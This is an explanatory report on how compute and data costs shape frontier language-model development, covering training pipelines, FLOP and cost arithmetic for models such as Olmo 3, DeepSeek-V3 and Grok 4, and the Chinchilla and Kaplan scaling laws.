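# How the cost of compute and data shapes frontier AI progress, and how labs divide spending between pre-training and post-training

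## How a frontier model is made and what its developer pays for

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people in the field call the most capable current ones frontier models. A handful of companies build them, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies have improved their models in large part by spending more on computation, data, and research into getting more out of both.

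A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Current models have from a few billion to more than a trillion of them. The model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text.

Loss measures how wrong those predictions are. It is calculated on text the model has not seen, by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better for both. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as a blind guess among four equally likely tokens.

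### From web pages to a base model

Companies at the frontier publish little about how they train their models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is one of the fullest public accounts of a modern model. It describes each stage of developing a model family, and the institute also released the data, code and intermediate versions. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

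The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, adult content, repetitive pages and languages other than English removed about 85% of them. The team then deleted exact copies, then near-copies, then boilerplate that recurred across pages, which cut the number of documents from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. Classifiers sorted these by topic and quality. Academic PDFs, computer code and mathematical text brought the pool to about 9 trillion tokens, from which the team drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion, three quarters of it web text.

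The team chose that mix by experiment. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on every candidate mix would have been far too expensive, so the team trained many small models instead, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens of text and a different mix of sources. They then fitted a formula to the results to predict which mix would do best. Models this small score no better than chance on many mathematics and coding tests, so the team measured how much probability they gave to the correct answers, which changes well before test scores do. The method assumes that a mix that suits a small model also suits a large one. This held reasonably well at one billion parameters, where the chosen mix of web text did worse than the unadjusted one on only 13 of 54 tasks. The same comparison at 32 billion parameters would have needed two full training runs.

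Pre-training then passed 5.5 trillion tokens through the large model in batches of about 8 million. After each batch, the training software calculated how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusted every parameter slightly to reduce it. This took about 45 days, first on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and later on 1,024. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world and will continue any text, but does not reliably do what a user asks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls this state "knowledge without behavior".

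Before post-training, the base model goes through mid-training, a shorter stage on higher-quality data. Olmo 3's mid-training mix held 100 billion tokens, made up of the best of the web text and large amounts of mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning written by other language models. The team ran this stage twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of parameters, and the averaged model scored better than either run alone. The team then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, rich in long documents, which increased the length of text it can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

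| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Tokens | Mathematics | Code | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 5.5 trillion | 48.4 | 29.8 | 71.7 |
| After mid-training | two runs of 100 billion | 69.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
| After long-document training | 100 billion | 61.4 | 39.7 | 76.2 |

Mid-training used less than 4% as many tokens as pre-training and raised the mathematics score by 21 points. Part of that large gain is real, but the team had built some of the mid-training data specifically for the tests used to measure it. One source consists of new problems modelled on the training questions of MATH, a benchmark included in the mathematics score. The long-document stage that followed lowered the score by 8 points.

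### From a base model to a product

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Many of the responses used to train Olmo 3's reasoning version include long step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

Preference training comes next. Writing example answers by hand is slow, but in this stage people only have to say which of two responses is better, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. In the classic version, developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a separate reward model that predicts human judgement, then adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Olmo 3's developers used a cheaper method called direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the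 comparisons. The gains can be large relative to the cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that OpenAI built InstructGPT with human comparisons in 2022, and that people preferred its answers to those of much larger base models.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that can be scored. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a programming task, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A complete attempt is called a rollout. If every rollout on a task fails, training has no success to reinforce, so the method depends on earlier stages having produced a model that can solve the task at least occasionally.

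Olmo 3's initial post-training took about nine days, compared with roughly 47 days for everything before it. Much of that post-training time went to repeated runs. For example, the team ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates in parallel because there is little theory to predict which will work. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the improved model as Olmo 3.1.

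The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same stages in the same order for Instella-MoE, an open model trained on AMD chips. Post-training recipes have changed faster than this overall sequence. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces them from InstructGPT's three steps, through the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning in 2025, to a 2026 pattern in which developers train many specialist models and merge them. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed this pattern, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single final model then learned from all of them by writing its own responses and matching the probabilities that the experts gave to each token.

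Once the model is on sale, its developer pays for inference, the computation that produces each answer. This cost grows with use and, unlike the cost of a training run, has no end date.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. The two are easy to mix up, so *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook, writes the speed as "FLOPs/s".

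Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows. When a token passes through a model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Generating text therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a derivation that *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out. Training needs that forward pass and also a backward pass, which traces the error back through the model. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, breaks the backward pass down: 2 FLOP per parameter to find how the error depends on the signals flowing between layers, and 2 more to find how it depends on the parameters themselves. The total is 6. With N parameters and D training tokens:

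training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For Olmo 3's pre-training, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimates 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), roughly 10 to 50 times as much. Generating one token with Olmo 3 takes about 64 billion FLOP. The model would have to generate about 16.5 trillion tokens, three times as many as it processed in pre-training, to use as much compute as pre-training did.

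The rules leave out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The compute it needs per token grows with the length of the text, and *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller formula that includes this growth. The omission hardly matters for short texts, but it matters a great deal at a million tokens. DeepSeek redesigned attention for V4-Pro and cut the arithmetic per token at that length to 27% of what V3.2 needed, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters per token.

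Many current models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes that compute in such models depends mainly on the number of active parameters, those a given token passes through. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, its pre-training compute is estimated at 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate it about 33-fold. The inactive parameters still take up memory.

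Developers pay for chip time, and chips spend much of it waiting for data or for one another. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model reached about 41% in pre-training, at 1,960 tokens per second on each chip. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens should take just under 32 days on 1,024 chips. Crashes, restarts and other engineering problems raised the actual total to the equivalent of about 40 days, which puts utilisation over the whole job closer to a third. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating rollouts, a task that keeps chips less busy than training does. The same FLOP can therefore cost several times as much in one stage as in another.

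### Three budgets

"What the model cost to train" can refer to three different sums. The narrowest is the cost of the final training run, which includes only the pre-training and post-training that directly produced the released model. The estimate for Olmo 3's 56 days, about $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, is close to this sum. It leaves out most of the work of finding the recipe, which the team had developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. For the mathematics part of the mid-training data alone, the team considered 25 sources and made 80 trial runs.

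In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list the uses of research compute besides final training runs: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas that may go nowhere, and whole models that are never released. These other uses accounted for most of the compute spending at the three companies they could examine. The split in FLOP is probably less lopsided than the split in spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

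Total compute also includes inference for customers. Epoch AI based its breakdown on press reports of OpenAI's 2024 accounts, which listed $3 billion for "training", a separate sum for "research" and $1.8 billion for inference. The $3 billion is not necessarily the cost of OpenAI's released models. Nobody outside the company knows where it drew the line between training and research, so Epoch AI combines the two. The underlying documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the rest of that year.

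Mixing up these budgets can reverse a conclusion about whether a developer is scaling up. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 likely took more total effort than GPT-4.5.

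All three budgets draw on much the same supply of chips. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, but even at that scale, researchers can't use the chip time that goes to serving customers. Researchers could use the same chips to train on more text in pre-training, generate better data, run longer reinforcement learning, or test an idea that makes all of these cheaper. With limited money, chips, data and time, the developer has to decide where the next dollar would improve the model most.

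## What one training run costs

Converting a FLOP count into money takes two steps. Dividing the count by the speed the chips sustain in practice gives the chip time, and multiplying that by a price gives the cost:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Developers of closed models, whose parameters are private, rarely publish any of these quantities. DeepSeek published most of them for V3, which it released in December 2024. People have quoted and misunderstood the resulting figure of $5.6 million ever since.

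### The formula applied to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At six FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about three times the figure for Olmo 3. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. It counted 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training, or about 54 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. Each chip therefore averaged about 343 trillion FLOP per second.

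Nvidia rates the H800 at about 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, which puts DeepSeek's utilisation at about 35%. But DeepSeek did most of its multiplications on 8-bit numbers, for which the rated speed is twice as high, and utilisation against that speed was only about 17%. A utilisation figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rated speed it uses. Measured against the 16-bit speed, DeepSeek's utilisation is similar to Olmo 3's 41%.

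Training on longer documents took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training only 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some observers doubted these numbers, but the arithmetic supports at least the chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to a model of this size and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10% of what DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million was roughly half of DeepSeek's figure, mostly because it assumed a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour. The close match in chip-hours shows that one run of this kind should take about that many, but not how many other runs came before it.

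A few other developers of open models have disclosed chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives the figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists those for OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Swiss model Apertus. The last column below uses DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour for every model, although the chips differ and would not all rent for the same price.

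| Model | Active parameters | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 30.84 million (H100) | $62 million |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 6 million (H200) | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 2.788 million (H800) | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss (120 billion parameters) | 5 billion | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million |

Llama 3.1 took 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3 and has 11 times as many active parameters. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so the difference in size accounts for nearly all of the gap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* counts the comparison as evidence of better methods, because DeepSeek-V3 performed as well or better. Gpt-oss has about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's active parameters but took three quarters as many chip-hours, so OpenAI must have used more tokens, done more post-training or run its chips less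 efficiently. We can't tell which, because OpenAI has not disclosed the number of tokens.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek said in the report that the total covers only the official training run. It leaves out earlier research and the trial runs in which the team tested architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out:

- the salaries of the people who designed and ran the training;
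- the work of collecting and cleaning 14.8 trillion tokens;
- the training of a separate reasoning model, from DeepSeek's R1 series, whose skills the team transferred to V3 during post-training;
- the computation needed to serve the finished model to users.

The $2 rental price is also an assumption. DeepSeek trained V3 on what it called its own cluster, so it didn't pay $5.576 million in rent, and it needed access to 2,048 chips before it could start. The total is a fair estimate of what someone who already had the training recipe, the data and the staff would pay to rent enough chips to repeat the run, but it gives little indication of what it cost to become able to do so.

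### Depreciation, rent and full development cost

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University, is the most detailed public estimate of what frontier training runs cost. It covers models published up to the end of 2023, so its figures are out of date, but later estimates still use its methods.

Their preferred method spreads the price of the hardware over its useful life, which accountants call amortisation. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. The team assumed that this happens at the rate at which chips improve per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip loses about 28% of its remaining value each year. A training run is charged for the value its chips lose while it runs:

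amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 × ln 10). The team then added the cost of electricity. On average, chips made up 44% of the combined total, the rest of the servers 29%, the network connecting them 17% and energy 9%.

The cloud method uses the formula at the start of this section with historical rental prices for each type of chip. Its cost estimates were about twice as high on average.

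For a third estimate, the team tried to count everything that went into developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's replication of GPT-3). They multiplied the compute of each final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4 to allow for experiments and failed attempts, then added the cost of research staff, which took a lot of guesswork. For most of the models, they took the number of contributors named in the developer's own paper, assumed that a typical contributor had spent about 20% of their time on the model, and priced that time at a median of $330,000 a year, including equity.

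Staff made up 29–49% of the total cost, and energy 2–6%. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), the team's summary, puts hardware at 47–67%, although the full paper gives an upper end of 64%. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share. The team thought it was unusually high because Google's paper named 941 contributors, against 284 for GPT-4, and because Google makes its own chips, called TPUs, and so gets them at low cost. Excluding equity, staff costs were a third of the total or less.

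### Four prices for GPT-4

Published estimates of GPT-4's training cost range from $40 million to $800 million. Most come from Cottier and colleagues. The estimate based on rental prices is from Stanford's 2024 AI Index, as reported by Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics.

| What is counted | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Value lost by the hardware during the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
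| Rent for the same chip-hours at cloud prices | $78 million |
| Value lost by the hardware over the whole of development | $90 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million |

The purchase price of a cluster can be 20 times the amortised cost of a training run. Suppose, to use round numbers, that a developer starts a three-month run on chips that came out two years earlier. The chips are now worth about 52% of their original price, and during the run they lose roughly 8% of that remaining value, or about 4% of the original price. On an $800 million cluster, this comes to $34 million before electricity. After the run, the developer still has the cluster and can use it for the next model or to serve customers.

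Rent is higher than depreciation because a cloud company also has to pay for its buildings and staff, cover the hours when nobody rents the chips, and make a profit. Large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals, so list prices overstate what they pay. The amortised method instead understates the cost because it leaves out the data centre around the cluster. Servers make up only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

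The choice of method can change which model was more expensive. Renting the hardware to train Gemini Ultra would have cost $191 million, far more than for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's amortised cost was only $30 million, less than GPT-4's, because it was calculated partly from what Google's TPUs cost to make. Google does not sell TPUs, so they have no market price. The amortised figure is closer to what the run cost Google, while an outsider would have had to pay something closer to the rental figure.

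The cluster's purchase price matters more than either in determining who can afford to compete. A company that wants to train at the frontier has to buy a cluster or persuade someone else to reserve one for it, even if a single run uses up little of the cluster's value.

### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They fitted this rate to 41 models, each of which ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. Rental costs grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year. Excluding models trained on Google's chips makes a larger difference, raising the rate to about 3 times a year.

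If costs grow 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they will reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. The team forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about a billion dollars by then. They also quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expected developers to spend close to that on a single run in 2024, but none is known to have done so. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent a total of about $500 million on compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its released models, including GPT-4.5.

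Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the most expensive training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which would cost about $490 million at rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. The depreciation method gives the same total, so estimates based on rental prices are not always double those based on depreciation. Electricity was a small part of the cost. The run used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost between $25 million and $62 million at Epoch AI's range of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

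The trend from GPT-4 implied a cost of about $310 million in July 2025, well below Grok 4's. A July 2026 copy of Epoch AI's research summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In *The price of the frontier* (2026), Dror Poleg charts the highest cost in Epoch AI's database, which had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 by July 2026. At 2.4 times a year, it would have risen about 18-fold.

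Even the Grok 4 estimate is loose. Epoch AI based it on what was known about Grok 3 and on xAI's vague public statements about how much more compute Grok 4 had used. The estimates of FLOP and chip-hours imply that each chip averaged 565 trillion FLOP per second, about 65% more than DeepSeek achieved. This is possible, particularly if xAI used 8-bit arithmetic. At DeepSeek's speed, though, the same number of FLOP would have taken about 405 million chip-hours and cost around $810 million. Errors of this size are normal in the field. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right to within a factor of three.

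There is no known public estimate of what it cost to train any closed model released in 2026. The billion-dollar forecast therefore remains unconfirmed, only weeks before its deadline. Developers can certainly afford such a run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But that sum also pays for research and serving customers, and it could cover one enormous run or dozens of smaller ones. A developer may well have already carried out a run costing more than a billion dollars that no one outside the company can confirm.

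### Why compute has grown faster than cost

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Cottier and colleagues found slower cost growth, 2.4-fold a year, in data from 2016 to 2023. At the dashboard's rates, compute would grow 125-fold and cost 43-fold over three years, so a dollar would buy nearly three times as much compute at the end as at the start.

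Better chips account for much of this. Performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but it barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. A developer that bought its cluster just before such a jump pays noticeably more per FLOP than one that bought just after it.

Part of the gain comes from doing the arithmetic less precisely. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. On recent Nvidia chips, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the rated speed. But rounding errors can build up over trillions of operations and spoil the training. DeepSeek kept the more sensitive steps at higher precision, and described V3 as the first demonstration that 8-bit training works on an extremely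 large model. Each halving can only happen once, and few remain below 8 bits. Cottier and colleagues left these savings out of their depreciation rate, which they based on chip performance at 32 bits.

Most of the growth in compute has had to be paid for, however. Epoch AI broke down the increase in compute since 2018 for models in the top ten:

| Source of growth | Increase per year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips in the cluster | 1.69 times |
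| Length of the run | 1.53 times |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times |

Utilisation contributed little, perhaps a factor of 1.1 a year, and only 22 models had usable data on it. Using more chips raises the cost roughly in proportion, so it doesn't make compute cheaper.

A run that lasts twice as long uses twice the chip-hours and costs about twice as much at rental or amortised prices, but it gives the developer twice the compute from the same cluster, without more chips or electrical power. Longer runs therefore help explain why compute has grown faster than power demand and the purchase price of clusters, which Cottier and colleagues found rising by about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the much slower growth in power demand over ten years to a 12-fold gain in the energy efficiency of hardware, an 8-fold gain from lower precision and a 4-fold increase in the length of runs.

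Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts early commits itself to the chips and methods available then. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and the model has to be ready by a fixed date, a run that starts L years before that date gets L years of computing, but with technology only e^(−gL) times as good as what will be available at the end. The product, L × e^(−gL), is largest when L = 1/g, so a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.35 times, which makes g about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months.

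Training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit in May 2027. That date is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029, and depends on the assumed pace of algorithmic progress. Once runs stop getting longer, increasing compute fivefold a year will require clusters to become five times faster every year, up from about 3.6 times now, and developers will have to buy or rent the extra chips.

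## Why each further gain from pre-training costs more

Using more chips and training for longer lower a model's loss, and developers can estimate by how much before they commit the money. They train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extrapolate it to the largest run they can afford. Under the best-known scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that training could still remove, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

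### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team found that a simple formula described their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants estimated from the runs. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The second and third terms are the penalties for having limited parameters and limited training text. Making the model larger shrinks only the second term and adding text shrinks only the third, so a developer who does just one of these soon gains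 very little.

The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after the model that DeepMind trained to test it, but the constants DeepMind published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts, then repeated the fit. The original constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's two other methods had pointed to about 20, the ratio it used for Chinchilla itself. DeepMind's researchers later confirmed that their fitting software had stopped before it found the best values. The corrected formula agrees with the ratio of 20:

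L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

The calculations below use these constants, some of which are still very uncertain. For example, the standard error of B is more than half the value of B.

### Dividing a budget between parameters and text

Suppose a developer has a fixed compute budget C. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so choosing the number of parameters also settles the number of tokens:

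D = C ÷ (6N)

Substituting this into the formula leaves a loss that depends only on N:

L(N) = E + A ÷ N^α + B × (6N ÷ C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises, because a larger model uses up the budget on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by N gives:

α × A ÷ N^α = β × B ÷ D^β

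The left side is proportional to the fall in loss from 1% more parameters, and the right side to the fall from 1% more tokens. Either one adds 1% to the compute bill. If parameters bought a larger fall than tokens, the developer could do better by moving some of the budget from text to size, so at the best split the two must be equal. Replacing D with C ÷ (6N) once more and solving for N gives:

N = G × (C ÷ 6)^(β ÷ (α + β))

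D = (1 ÷ G) × (C ÷ 6)^(α ÷ (α + β))

where G = (αA ÷ βB)^(1 ÷ (α + β))

With the corrected constants, G is about 0.12 and the two exponents are 0.51 and 0.49. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use about 3.3 times as many parameters and 3.1 times as many tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues also reached this result without assuming the formula. They trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. The best size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49. The ratio of 20 has held up in later checks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

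This result, however, is for one kind of model and data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that choices about training and curve fitting can change the answer significantly.

### Why an earlier law favoured larger models

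Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), mostly at OpenAI, gave very different advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of text only to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. This finding influenced the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Other developers trained even larger models on about the same amount of text.

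DeepMind suspected that the two laws differed because Kaplan's team had used the same long learning-rate schedule for every model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it over the course of a run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) by reproducing Kaplan's setup and changing one thing at a time.

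| Setup, with each change added to the last | Best size grows with compute to the power |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute in the model's final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate on a schedule that fits each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no lowering | 0.50 |

The schedule made little difference. The warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, mattered more. In Kaplan's setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. (The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team had adjusted its own raw result, 0.88, to allow for an unsuitable batch size.)

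Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give a partly overlapping explanation. Kaplan's team measured model size without counting embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers the model can use. Embedding parameters are a negligible part of a large model but a large part of a small one, and none of Kaplan's models had more than 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan's team had trained, left out the embedding parameters as that team had, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78.

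In both explanations, the error arose because Kaplan's team extrapolated quirks of small models to large ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that moving from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2, and by a factor of 4 for one on the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

### What each tenfold increase buys

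At the speed and rental price that DeepSeek reported for V3, 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $1.6 million. Applying this price to the corrected formula gives the best model for each budget:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall in loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9 billion | 184 billion | 2.141 | | $16,000 |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 566 billion | 2.032 | 0.109 | $160,000 |
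| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.960 | 0.072 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 0.048 | $16 million |
| 10²⁶ | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 | 0.032 | $160 million |
| 10²⁷ | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 1.859 | 0.021 | $1.6 billion |

When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the part of the loss above E is proportional to C^(−αβ ÷ (α + β)), or C^(−0.178). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts this part by 34%, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, this part will fall by a quarter each year even if methods don't improve.

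The gain per dollar shrinks much faster. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP costs an extra $1.5 million, or about $200,000 for each 0.01 reduction in loss. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ costs an extra $1.5 billion, or about $690 million for each 0.01 reduction.

The pattern in the table is more reliable than the individual numbers. The last four rows use more compute than Chinchilla did, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The standard error of E is 0.03, which is larger than the fall in loss in the last row. DeepMind's original constants would give a 30% reduction per tenfold increase in compute instead of 34%. The price is also rough, since the estimates for Grok 4 imply about $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. The last row also assumes 50 trillion tokens of suitable text, which may be hard to find.

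Better methods and data can lower the whole curve. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) makes the most striking recent claim of this kind. Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, reports that it matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. These are the company's own measurements, mostly on private test data. But even Magic's improved recipe shows diminishing returns. On private code, its loss fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 over four runs, each with roughly ten times the compute of the one before. (Magic measures loss in bits per byte of text, which allows comparisons between models that divide text into different tokens.)

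### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Increasing training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers the total loss by only 1.7%, but it lowers the part that training can remove by a third. The rest, E, is most of the total and can't be reduced by training. Small differences in loss per token also add up over a long text. If a model's average loss per token on a 1,000-token document falls by 0.03, the probability it assigns to the whole document rises by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

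DeepMind's test of its own scaling law shows that a small drop in loss can come with much higher scores on tasks. DeepMind had trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It then used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles fell from 7.75 to 7.16, a drop in loss of only 0.08. Yet accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test rose from 60.0% to 67.6%, and average accuracy on 62 varied BIG-bench tasks rose from 54.4% to 65.1%.

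Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were uneven. Both models scored 81.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and Chinchilla did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. DeepMind had also changed the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), the way text was divided into tokens and the mix of data, so the new split may not explain all of the improvement. Chinchilla's training text was also four times as long as Gopher's, which made it more likely to include some of the test passages.

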